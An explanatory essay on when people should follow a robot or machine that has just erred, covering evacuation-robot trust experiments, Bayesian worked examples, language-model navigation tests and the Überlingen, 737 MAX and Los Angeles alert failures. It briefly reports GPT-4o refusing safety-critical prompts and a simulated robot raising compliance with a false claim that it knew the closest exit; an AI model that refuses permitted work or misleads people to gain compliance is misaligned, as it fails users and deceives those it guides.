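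None of these experiments properly tested the responsibility explanation, which would require telling some participants that they would be held responsible for the outcome and others that the robot's owner would be.

### Fear and hurry

Stress is often said to narrow attention to whatever is most prominent, so a frightened person would notice a robot with lights and moving arms and miss a small exit sign. Few participants noticed the sign in the Georgia Tech corridor, which fits this explanation. But a robot outside a meeting room is unusual, and they might have stared at it just as hard without any smoke.

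People can follow a faulty machine without being afraid. The lunch guests were in no danger, and Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was difficult but not particularly stressful. Participants could look at the last photograph for as long as they liked, and most still switched.

A tight time limit isn't enough to make people follow a faulty robot either. In the browser office, most people ignored the robot that had wandered, although they had only 30 seconds to get out. In the virtual mazes, people were less likely to accept the robot's help when playing to survive than when playing for money. If urgency alone made people comply, those playing to survive should have accepted help more often.

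Neither result rules out an effect of real fear, because a countdown on a screen is less frightening than smoke. Holbrook and colleagues suggest another way fear might matter. People tend to see human qualities in machines, and resisting this seems to take mental effort. Someone preoccupied with a fire may be less able to make that effort, and so may treat the robot more like a companion who is trying to help. The drone experiments did not test this hypothesis.

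To test the effect of fear directly, researchers could put the same robot, with the same earlier mistake, in a calm version and a frightening version of the same building. They could track where people looked and measure their heart rates. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, so we can't tell from them how much fear contributed to people following the robot in the smoky corridor.

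### Mistakes that cost a robot its influence

Robots do lose influence when they make certain kinds of mistake. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues reported an example in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Science Robotics, 2026). They used Pepper, a child-sized commercial humanoid robot. According to George Mason University's *when robot breaks your trust your brain knows it*, fifty men each spent around two and a half hours talking and making decisions with it.

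About half of the men met an expressive Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact, and the others met one that stayed almost motionless. According to *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, a report on the Israeli news site Srugim, a hidden operator ran both versions from a script. The first two sessions went smoothly. In the third, Pepper interrupted the men, gave irrelevant answers, reasoned badly and kept asking them to repeat themselves.

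Four of the researchers write in a popular account, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), that these errors reduced both trust in the robot and its influence, whether or not it was expressive. Srugim reports that the expressive robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half.

This looks like the opposite of what happened with the home robot, where mistakes lowered people's ratings but didn't change their behaviour. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of mistakes the robots made. Pepper's errors included pushing illogical suggestions, so people who took less of its advice were partly rejecting advice they could tell was bad by thinking about it. The visitor in the smoky corridor can't judge a robot's directions that way, because a pointing arm looks the same whether the exit behind it is open or blocked.

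Pepper's participants also lost nothing by ignoring the robot, because they could keep their own idea if a suggestion made no sense. An evacuee who ignores a robot still has to choose a way out, and may not know one.

If every participant met the faulty robot last, after more than an hour of conversation, boredom or fatigue may also have caused some of the drop. But the two earlier good sessions should also have given people confidence in Pepper, and the drop happened anyway.

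*Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) predicted that people would trust a robot more if its previous failure had been in an unrelated task. The results pointed that way, but only nine people took part, so this is barely evidence. The Georgia Tech results similarly hinted that only errors made during the emergency itself discouraged anyone from following the robot. If both findings hold up, people stop following a robot when its mistake clearly concerns what it is now telling them to do.

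Trust and behaviour were more closely linked for the expressive Pepper than for the motionless one. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* reports that a man's trust in the expressive robot predicted whether he later took its advice, while trust in the motionless one did not. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* likewise reports that loss of trust affected behaviour when the robot was expressive. So the gap Salem and colleagues found between ratings and behaviour may apply mainly to machines that people don't treat as social partners.

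However, two groups of about 25 men each are weak evidence for such a strong claim, because a correlation can easily appear in one group that size and not in another by chance.

The researchers attribute the difference to people taking the expressive robot's errors personally. Using a sensor worn on the forehead, they found more activity in brain areas that help people judge others' intentions after the expressive robot's errors, but not after the motionless robot's. Oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, also rose. The higher a man's oxytocin while the expressive robot was making errors, the less he trusted it and the less advice he took.

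The explanation is plausible, but the brain findings came from exploratory analyses, and activity in those areas doesn't reveal what a person is thinking. DT Next's *New brain study* notes that the participants were all young men who met only one model of robot.

### Do people follow humanlike robots more?

In the drone experiments, robots that talked and reacted like a person changed people's minds slightly more often than one that only displayed text. However, Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist with a doctorate from Georgia Tech, found that people liked humanlike agents more but obeyed them less. The two findings can't both hold everywhere, and a designer choosing a voice for an evacuation guide needs to know which one applies.

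Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes her four experiments. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an artificial agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they thought the agent was, the less often they changed their answers. The second used moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, and again people preferred the humanlike agent but listened more to the robotic one.

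The third experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. People who played against a humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played against a robotic one stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted that people would retaliate against a humanlike agent that didn't cooperate. In the fourth experiment, a driving simulation with a self-driving car, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

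Scott-Sharoni's explanation is that people see machines as more objective than humans (automation bias), so an agent that seems more human loses some of that advantage. The university concludes that robotic agents are the better choice when safety depends on compliance. But the driving simulation, the closest of the four to a safety-critical task, gave the least clear result. The university's account also omits sample sizes and effect sizes, so the differences could be large or trivial.

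The drone experiments found a small effect in the other direction. In the laboratory, whether the robot was physically in the room or projected made no detectable difference. Online, Holbrook and colleagues compared an animated humanoid, a machine with cameras that talked in the same humanlike way, and the same machine giving its opinions in a text box. When the robot disagreed, people changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of cases with the humanoid, 68.9 percent with the talking machine and 65.1 percent with the text box. Talking added three or four percentage points to the robot's influence, and the humanoid's face and body added nothing further.

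Even those few points are uncertain. The paper's regression estimates seem to have the opposite sign from its percentages. The talking versions also argued their case aloud, with lines such as "I still think these are allies", so people may have responded to the argument rather than to anything humanlike about the speaker. The humanoid may have been slightly better at getting people to switch, but it was worse at convincing them that they had been wrong. Their confidence rose by 2.6 points after switching with the humanoid, compared with 6.8 points with the text box.

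Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) reports on a study of the robot BERT2, in which an expressive assistant was likely to win more trust even if it made mistakes. According to Holbrook and colleagues, people rated a robot that made an obvious error and then reacted with humanlike expressions as more trustworthy than a neutral one that had made no error. The reaction probably helped repair trust, as an apology would. It affected what people thought of the robot, but Scott-Sharoni's results give reason not to assume that they would also have obeyed it more.

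The studies are easier to reconcile when set side by side:

| Task | What the machine got wrong | What people could do instead | Effect of humanlike behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying drone targets | Random advice, with no visible error | Rely on a hazy memory | Slightly more switching, if any |
| Trivia and moral questions | No errors reported | Keep their own answer | Less influence |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Failed to cooperate | Stop cooperating | More retaliation |
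| Decisions with Pepper | Interruptions and bad reasoning | Keep their own choice | Loss of trust more closely tied to behaviour |
| Working with BERT2 | An obvious error, then an expressive reaction | Not a test of obedience | Higher ratings |

Humanlike behaviour seems to do the most harm when a machine behaves badly as a partner. People resent an interruption or a betrayal more when the machine seems like a person. When nothing has visibly gone wrong, the effect is small or depends on the task. A robotic agent may sound like a reference book, which is an advantage in a trivia quiz but may be less of one when people are judging whether a partner wants to help.

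A wrong turn is an error of competence and is unlikely to insult anyone. On this account, an evacuation robot that gets lost should lose less trust by being expressive than Pepper did. It may even gain some trust if it reacts sensibly to its mistake, as BERT2 did. But if the robot is still lost, people would be better off not trusting it.

Time pressure could change this, but the table can't show how because it covers trivia questions, restaurant bills and conversations with Pepper, not emergencies. Someone in a hurry may overlook a robot's rudeness, or may be much less patient with it.

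None of these studies compared whether people follow an expressive robot and a plain one through the same smoky corridor after both have made the same wrong turn. Nor did any have the same robot make a navigation error with some people and interrupt others, then give both groups the same directions to an exit. If people do take a humanlike robot's rudeness personally, the expressive robot should lose more followers after interrupting people than after getting lost, while a plain robot should lose at least as many after getting lost as after interrupting.

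## When is it reasonable to follow a machine that has just erred?

It is reasonable to follow a robot that has just made a mistake if its route is still more likely to be safe than the best one a person could find without it. The mistake makes the robot's route less likely to be safe, but it doesn't change the person's chance of finding a safe route without the robot, which may be very low in thick smoke.

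Wagner and colleagues model following a robot as a gamble, but their model doesn't quite make this comparison. In their model, a situation involves trust only if following a reliable robot has the best outcome, following an unreliable one has the worst, and not following falls in between. The outcome of not following must also be nearly the same whatever the robot does. These conditions suit a trust fall, in which one person leans backwards for another to catch, because anyone who declines to lean stays on their feet. But an evacuee who doesn't follow the robot is also taking a gamble, on their own route.

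A visitor only has to choose between a robot and an exit sign when they point in different directions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone takes an AI's recommendation when it differs from a human's. A visitor who turns left because the robot and the sign both point left hasn't relied on the robot in this sense.

### A worked example

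Suppose nine in ten evacuation robots work properly and one in ten is faulty. In an emergency, a working robot gives correct directions 98 percent of the time and a faulty one 40 percent. On an ordinary tour of the building, a working robot takes a visibly wrong turn 5 percent of the time and a faulty one 60 percent. These numbers and those in the calculations that follow are invented.

Before the tour, the chance that the robot will give correct directions in a fire is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 0.92.

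A wrong turn lowers the chance that the robot is sound. We can calculate the new chance with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Out of 1,000 such robots, 900 are sound, and 45 of those would take a wrong turn. Of the 100 faulty ones, 60 would. So 45 of the 105 robots that take a wrong turn are sound, or 43 percent. The chance that the robot's directions are correct is now 0.43 × 0.98 + 0.57 × 0.40, or about 65 percent. A second wrong turn, independent of the first, lowers the chance that the robot is sound to 6 percent and the chance that its directions are correct to 43 percent.

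The visitor may have one of two alternatives. In the first case, she knows an exit that has a 0.8 chance of being safe. In the second, she and a stranger are both lost, and the stranger guesses at a way out with a 0.3 chance of being right.

| Wrong turns on the tour | Chance the robot is sound | Chance its directions are correct | If she knows an exit (0.80) | If she has a stranger's guess (0.30) |
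|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.92 | Follow the robot | Follow the robot |
| One | 0.43 | 0.65 | Take the exit | Follow the robot |
| Two | 0.06 | 0.43 | Take the exit | Follow the robot |

After one wrong turn, she should refuse to follow the robot in the first case but follow the same robot in the second. The stranger's guess would never become the better choice, however many wrong turns the robot made, because even a faulty robot in this example is right 40 percent of the time.

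Her initial confidence in the robot also matters. If she had been 97 percent sure that it was sound, instead of 90 percent, its directions would still have an 82 percent chance of being correct after one wrong turn, and she should follow it past the exit she knows. Someone who assumes that a hospital wouldn't put an untested robot in its corridors starts with roughly this much confidence. She reasons correctly from that assumption, though it may be wrong.

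The comparison also makes the Georgia Tech experiments harder to judge than the word "overtrust" in the 2016 paper's title suggests. In the browser version, nearly everyone who refused to follow the robot got out, so refusing was a good choice. In the real corridor, the familiar way out was smoky. One reader of Schneier on Security objected that people learn all their lives not to walk into smoke, so it was unsurprising that they followed the robot to the back of the building. If the smoke had cut a participant's chance of getting out by the familiar route to 0.5, following a robot with a 0.65 chance of being right would have been the better choice. Nobody measured what participants believed about that route, so we can't say how many were mistaken. Staying with a robot that points into a dark room with no visible exit is a much clearer case of overtrust.

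### Unequal losses and the cost of delay

The visitor can turn back from some wrong routes but not others, and so far the example has treated them all as equally bad. For each route, she should multiply the chance that it is unsafe by how much she would lose if it were, then add how much she would lose through the time it takes. She should choose the route with the lower total.

Suppose the robot is pointing into a stairwell whose doors lock behind her, where a mistake would lose her 100 points. The corridor she came by has only an even chance of being clear, but if she meets fire there, she can turn back and lose only 20 points. After one wrong turn, the robot has a 0.35 chance of being wrong again, so its route has an expected loss of 0.35 × 100 = 35 points, while hers has an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 = 10. She should try the corridor first, even though it is less likely to be clear. The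 stairwell would be the better choice only if the robot's chance of being right exceeded 0.90, as it did before the wrong turn.

She might also have time to look before choosing. Go back to the exit that is safe with probability 0.8, and suppose that a glance down the corridor would tell her for certain whether she can use it. Four times in five she can, and otherwise she falls back on the robot. This gives her a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.93 chance of choosing a safe route, compared with 0.80 if she heads for the exit and can't change her mind. Looking is worthwhile if the delay reduces her chances by less than 13 percentage points. If the robot had made no mistakes, looking would have gained her only about 6 points, so the wrong turn roughly doubles the value of a glance down the corridor. (All this assumes that the robot's route is no more likely to fail when the exit is blocked. A large fire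 might block both.)

Listening to a robot's explanation also takes time. Nayyar and colleagues compared a one-sentence explanation from a robot with a long one that described its camera and its knowledge of the exits. The long version added about seven and a half seconds to the evacuation and did not increase the number of people who followed the robot.

### Two errors may have one cause

The chance of correct directions falls to 0.43 after a second wrong turn only if the errors are independent. If the same locked door caused both wrong turns, the second adds no new evidence about the robot, and the chance should stay at 0.65. If the errors are partly related, the chance falls to somewhere in between. Suppose that after one wrong turn a sound robot has a 40 percent chance of making another, because the obstacle is still there, while a faulty one has an 80 percent chance. The chance of correct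 directions after two wrong turns is then 0.56.

Errors by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often cluster. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025) tested models on questions about compass directions, built from a small number of templates. GPT-4.5 preview got every question wrong from one template, which concerned a road. On that template, 91 percent of its answers were off by 90 degrees, as if it had given the direction in which the road ran. Someone who counted each answer as a separate failure would conclude that the model was hopeless at directions in general, though it may have had only one misunderstanding.

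A shared cause isn't always reassuring, because it may also affect the directions the robot gives in an emergency. For five of the models in that study, the most common confusion was an answer 180 degrees off, which in a building would send people back towards the fire. Suppose the robot's fault is a map stored the wrong way round, so that a faulty robot is right in an emergency only 10 percent of the time. After a single wrong turn, the chance of correct directions then falls to 0.48. Two errors with one cause are weaker evidence of a fault than two independent errors, but if the robot does have a fault and it persists, its next direction is probably wrong too.

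### Does getting lost on a tour matter in a fire?

Another assumption in the example is that robots which get lost on tours are worse guides in emergencies. Daniel, a commenter on Schneier on Security's post about the 2016 experiment, disputed this. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so taking visitors to a meeting room was only a secondary task, and he saw no reason why failing at that should make it bad at its main job. He thought a proper test would have had the robot fail in one emergency and then reappear in another.

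Another commenter, boog, replied that both jobs consist of leading people from one place to another. A third, blake, asked whether anyone expected different route-finding software to start when the siren went off. This is a good reply for many faults, since a robot would presumably use the same map, wheels and estimate of its own position for both jobs. It is weaker for faults tied to a particular place, because satellite navigation, as a commenter called paul pointed out, gets some journeys wrong and others right.

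The answer changes even if Daniel is only partly right. Suppose half of the faulty robots have a fault that affects only tours, so they give correct emergency directions 98 percent of the time, as sound robots do. After one wrong turn, the chance of correct directions is then 0.81 instead of 0.65, which is just enough to make the robot a better choice than the known exit. The arithmetic is the same if someone repairs half of the faulty robots between the tour and the fire. Another commenter noted that the Georgia Tech participants who saw their robot break down might have assumed that the person who took charge of it had also fixed it.

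Tests of language models give Daniel some support. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five models on navigation problems, with each problem run 100 times. In some problems, the model had to trace a route around obstacles on a map drawn in text characters. In others, it had to choose which way to go in a fire. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every run on the two harder maps but chose the exit in every run of the harder evacuation problem. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved the same two maps in 93 and 73 percent of runs but chose the exit in only 67 percent of runs of that evacuation problem.

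Judging these models by their map-reading would have led someone to choose the worse evacuation guide, which shows that skill at one navigation task need not carry over to another. But drawing a route on a grid of symbols has little in common with picking one of four described directions. A tour and an evacuation of the same building are much more alike, so the result doesn't show that a robot that gets lost on one floor can find its way around that floor five minutes later.

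### A hazard that only the robot can sense

Some apparent errors are correct decisions based on information that the person relying on the machine doesn't have. An exit sign, for example, may point away from a door because fire is about to reach it. This possibility affects whether it is reasonable to follow the machine.

The first is the tour, where the example supposed that working robots take a turn that looks wrong 5 percent of the time. If they often go around wet floors, trolleys and crowds that a visitor hasn't noticed, the figure might be 30 percent. A detour would then be much weaker evidence of a fault, and the chance that the robot gives correct emergency directions after one would be 0.87. Following the robot becomes a better choice than using the known exit once working robots make such detours about 15 percent of the time.

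The emergency itself also matters, because where the robot points is evidence about the exit as well as about the robot. The example ignored this and kept the chance that the known exit is safe at 0.80 wherever the robot pointed. Suppose that a sound robot directs people away from a safe nearby exit 10 percent of the time and away from a blocked one 95 percent of the time, while a faulty robot points away half the time whether or not the exit is safe. If a robot that has made no errors points away from the exit, the chance that the exit is safe falls from 0.80 to 0.38, so the visitor should follow the robot even though the exit looks fine to her.

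If the robot has already got lost once, the same gesture should persuade her much less. The chance that the exit is safe falls to about 0.65, and the chance that the robot's own route is safe falls to 0.57, because in this example faulty robots point away from good exits more often than working ones do. The exit is still the better choice, but by 9 percentage points instead of 15. A visible error therefore makes a robot less able to warn people about dangers they can't see, even when the robot is right.

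A robot that has erred could try to get people to follow it again by saying that it has information. In the simulation by Nayyar and colleagues, about 12 percent of people followed the flawed robot away from a running crowd when it gave no message. When the reason it gave was that it was a robot, 25 percent did, although that difference could be due to chance. When it displayed a message that it knew the closest exit, 44 percent did. That message was false because both exits were equally far away, and a robot programmed to display it would do so even if its map were wrong. A message should change someone's mind only if a working robot is more likely to give it than a faulty one. "There is fire behind that door" can pass this test if the robot shows it only when a heat sensor detects something.

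The crowd also deserves some suspicion. If fifty people run the same way but most are following whoever ran first, their choice is closer to one independent opinion than to fifty.

### How often do AI guides choose the right way?

A visitor would need figures such as how often a working evacuation robot gives correct directions in a fire, but none exist for any robot in service. The closest measurements come from studies of language models answering written questions about fires, and the study by Han and colleagues is the most direct.

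In the evacuation problems, a model read a description of what lay in front, behind, to the left and to the right, then chose one of the four directions. The easy version described only a fire in a building. The hard version mentioned that the user's important thesis materials were in the lab. The researchers included an answer that led to a server room the description never mentioned, to see whether a model would choose an option with no support at all.

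| Model | Chose correctly, easy version | Chose correctly, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Llama-3-8b | 100 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

When Gemini 2.5 Flash went wrong, it sent the user to a professor's office to fetch the documents in 32 runs and to the server room in one. A person who heard "go to the professor's office" during a fire would probably notice the problem. If the same model were steering a robot that drove off down the corridor without saying where it was going, she would have no way to tell that it was heading to the office for thesis notes.

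A model with a perfect score of 100 out of 100 could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.6 percent, according to the study's 95 percent confidence intervals. All 100 runs used the same question, so they measure only how consistently a model answers one description of one fire. Small changes in wording might change the results a great deal. In another of the study's tasks, a model had to work out which way a character faced after a series of turns. GPT-5 scored 98 percent on the easy version, 82 percent on the normal one and 100 percent on the hard one, a pattern that difficulty can't explain. The paper also reports that GPT-4o refused to answer safety-critical prompts, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 98.

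All five are older models, and newer ones may well do better, but the two Gemini results are a reason to test that.

Other tests suggest that results depend heavily on what information a model has. *Chemist Eye* (2025) used small image-interpreting models to move laboratory robots away from accidents. With a flat map and no extra context, LLaVA-7B succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, and it succeeded in all 10 when it also had a list of the available positions. A second model improved only from 2 to 3. The most frequent mistake was to leave a robot too close to the accident. Ten trials is very few, and the models were positioning robots rather than leading people, but an evacuation guide would also have to choose a place away from danger on a map.

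*LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding* (2025) tested walking directions in ordinary conditions and found errors in 49.46 percent of the responses. The researchers say that these errors did not disrupt the user's overall progress, since many were slips such as naming a shop on the wrong side or two shops in the wrong order. Someone strolling through a shopping centre can correct for such slips, but someone feeling through smoke for the second door on the left may not be able to. Some directions also took the viewpoint of a person looking at the map instead of a person in the corridor, which would swap left and right for anyone walking towards the bottom of the map.

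Han and colleagues conclude that today's models are better suited to assisting with decisions than to making them alone, which seems right for the models they tested. None of these studies put a language model in charge of a robot leading people through a burning building, so their percentages can't replace the invented 98 and 40 in the worked example.

### One wrong direction in a hundred

*Safety Not Found (404)* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, calls figures like 99 percent accuracy "dangerously misleading" because one run in every hundred could end in catastrophe. Whether a 1 percent error rate is too high depends on how people would do without the guide. If 5 percent of 1,000 evacuees would take a dangerous route on their own, 50 people would be in danger. A guide that misdirected 1 percent would endanger 10, so everyone who followed it would have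 been right to do so, including those 10.

The same error rate can produce very different disasters. Suppose that 1,000 evacuees each have a phone app that chooses a route independently and errs 1 percent of the time. On average, the apps send 10 people the wrong way, and the chance that they misdirect nobody is only about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose that a single system controls every exit sign and also errs 1 percent of the time. On average, it misdirects all 1,000 people in one fire out of 100 and nobody in the rest.

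Phone directions and signs each misdirect an average of 10 people, and a visitor who follows either has a 99 percent chance of being right. But the ten people with bad phone directions would see nearly everyone else going another way, which might make them stop and think. If the signs are wrong, the mistake looks correct because everyone is going the same way.

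## What do real failures show about obeying or overruling a machine?

Autonomous evacuation guides have no record in real fires, but for decades aircraft have carried machines that give urgent instructions. When people die after obeying or overruling one, investigators try to reconstruct every decision. Over Überlingen in 2002, a crew overruled a machine that was working properly. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, crews tried and failed to overrule a machine acting on false data. Those pilots were professionals, so the false evacuation alerts sent to millions of phones in Los Angeles in January 2025 are closer to what a visitor in a burning building would face.

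### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller was directing both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects a likely collision and instructs the pilots how to avoid it. The Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb, but the controller ordered them to descend, and they descended. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their own TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided, and everyone on board both planes died.

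*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, describes how TCAS works. A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and its bearing from a directional antenna, and it reads the altitude from the reply. Every second, it recalculates the time until the closest approach. At the altitude of these two flights, it gives a general "traffic" warning at 48 seconds and an instruction to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, at 35 seconds. The units in the two aircraft coordinate by radio, so if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend".

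| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, but the controller missed it |
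| 8 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's pilots were already starting to descend when they heard "climb". A copilot pointed out the command to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The discussion ended when the controller told them again to descend.

The crew had reasons to trust the controller. He had radar, and he had now given them the instruction twice. Their flight manual described controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout as the most important protection against collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The international rules left the choice to the pilots' best judgment. Neither pilot had ever practised following an advisory in a simulator.

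But the controller knew less than they supposed. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual collision alert, and nothing on his screen indicated that the alert was missing. Controllers in Karlsruhe got their own alert about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him without getting through. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

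The collision happened because only one crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet at impact, so if the Boeing had ignored its own advisory and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed too, they would have been climbing while the Boeing descended. TCAS can reverse its advisories when a crew does the opposite, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended at nearly the same rate, so they never met that condition.

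Three months later, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Britain's current rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. There was already a case for such a rule before Überlingen. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board came within 35 feet of each other after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS (Albright, 2012).

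### Would the same rule suit an evacuation robot?

The machine can be wrong, but the TCAS rule is based on the assumption that in the last 35 seconds neither the pilot nor the controller is likely to know better, and that guessing differently from the other crew could be fatal. The BFU accepts in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but points out that they have no better basis for it than TCAS. At night, they can't reliably judge another aircraft's altitude by eye.

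An evacuation robot meets few of the conditions that make this rule sensible. TCAS gets its data separately from the controller's radar, so the faults in Zurich did not affect it. A robot with its own heat sensors would have some of this independence, but one that takes its map and fire readings from the building's network would share any errors with the exit signs. Regulators had also certified the TCAS equipment in both aircraft, while autonomous evacuation guides have no comparable approval. Pilots learn to begin responding to an advisory within five seconds, whereas a hospital visitor has probably never seen the robot before.

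Coordination is the most important difference. No system ensures that a robot, an exit sign and a fire marshal all give compatible directions. A visitor who refuses to follow a robot also doesn't usually endanger the people who do, except perhaps by walking against them in a narrow corridor. So the main reason for making pilots obey hardly applies to the visitor.

Even TCAS can give bad instructions when something interferes with its radio signals. Several crews received false alerts near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 1 March 2025. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the aviation regulator and a senator blamed tests of anti-drone equipment. According to FlightGlobal, the head of the regulator confirmed to the senator that the Navy had been using the same radio band as TCAS. FLYING's *Secret Service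 Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied involvement and that one crew had an alert at about 1,200 feet, which leaves little room for an unnecessary descent. Alerts like this justify the British rule's exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft.

### One sensor and two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could lower the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilots. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

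On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor was misaligned. It wrongly showed the nose as too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could raise it again with electric switches, but this didn't correct the sensor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Bellamy (2019) reports that the investigators made 89 findings and named no single cause. They faulted the sensor, the design of MCAS, the regulator's oversight, and the pilots' training and reporting.

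A crew could stop MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, but first they had to realise that the stabiliser was the problem. Other warnings made this difficult. A false angle-of-attack reading could also set off an alert that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the stick-shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots usually escape a stall by lowering the nose, so a pilot could have taken the stick-shaker as independent evidence that MCAS was right to do so, when both were responding to the same bad sensor. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) lists multiple alerts, which overwhelmed the crew, among the reasons they did not respond effectively.

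After that crash, Boeing and regulators told airlines about MCAS and how to counteract it. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required airlines to give pilots written instructions but not formal training. In March 2019, the crew of another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, identified the problem and used the cutout, but the plane crashed soon after take-off, killing everyone on board.

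AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* summarises the cockpit recording, which suggests that the first officer proposed switching off the stabiliser's motor, the captain agreed, and the first officer reported that he had done it. But switching off the motor left the stabiliser where MCAS had moved it and also disabled the pilots' own electric switches. They still had a hand-operated wheel for moving the stabiliser, but the recording suggests that about half a minute later both pilots strained to turn the wheel and couldn't.

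The aircraft was flying too fast for the wheel to be much use. FlightGlobal reports that the engines stayed at high thrust because the automatic throttle was also responding to the false sensor data, and that the aircraft accelerated towards 340 knots. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so for the same deflection they are about 85 percent greater at 340 knots than at 250. The cutout stopped the nose-down commands too late for the pilots to undo their effect by hand.

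Investigators disagreed about how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing for not providing procedures on MCAS and not answering the airline's safety questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. According to AIN (2022), the NTSB said that raising the nose with the electric switches would have kept the control forces manageable, even after the cutout. Flightradar24 reports that the NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews.

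The NTSB may well be right that a crew could have saved the aircraft, but a safety system should meet a higher standard. The pilots had to recognise the fault, reduce thrust, raise the nose with the electric trim and only then cut the trim's power, all while a stall warning shook the control column. One crew didn't know about MCAS and the other did, and both lost control. People who are told they can switch a machine off also need time to recognise the fault and a way to recover once the machine has stopped.

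Boeing's redesign made safety depend less on the crew diagnosing the fault. Boeing said MCAS would now activate only if two sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. It would also never push the nose down so far that the pilots couldn't counter it by pulling back on the control column. A pilot who doesn't know what is wrong will still probably pull back when the nose drops, and after the redesign that should be enough to counter MCAS.

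A visitor following a robot through a smoky building could face a problem similar to the Ethiopian crew's. If she decides the robot is lost after it has led her through three corridors, she can stop following it immediately, but she still has to get back to the entrance. Refusing to follow it at the first junction would have been much easier.

### Ten million phones in Los Angeles

At around 4 p.m. on 9 January 2025, phones across Los Angeles County displayed an evacuation warning "for your area". The county had meant it for people near the Kenneth Fire, in and around Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills. The warning reached nearly ten million people, according to a letter from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025). The much larger Palisades and Eaton fires were also burning in the county, so the warning was believable even to people who lived far from the Kenneth Fire.

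County staff had set the alert up correctly. A congressional inquiry led by Garcia later found that the location data was not saved to the federal channel that carries local alerts (Insurance Journal, 2025). Genasys, which supplied the software, thought a network disruption might be responsible. Without a map boundary, the alert went to the whole county. The Long Beach Post reports that Genasys failed to notify the county that the boundary was missing.

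We know that the boundary went missing, but the reason is less certain. The network disruption is only the supplier's explanation. The inquiry suggested that the county's independent reviewers might investigate it further, but KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that their review left out the false alert. Officials said that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, and that Garcia's report had already dealt with the alert.

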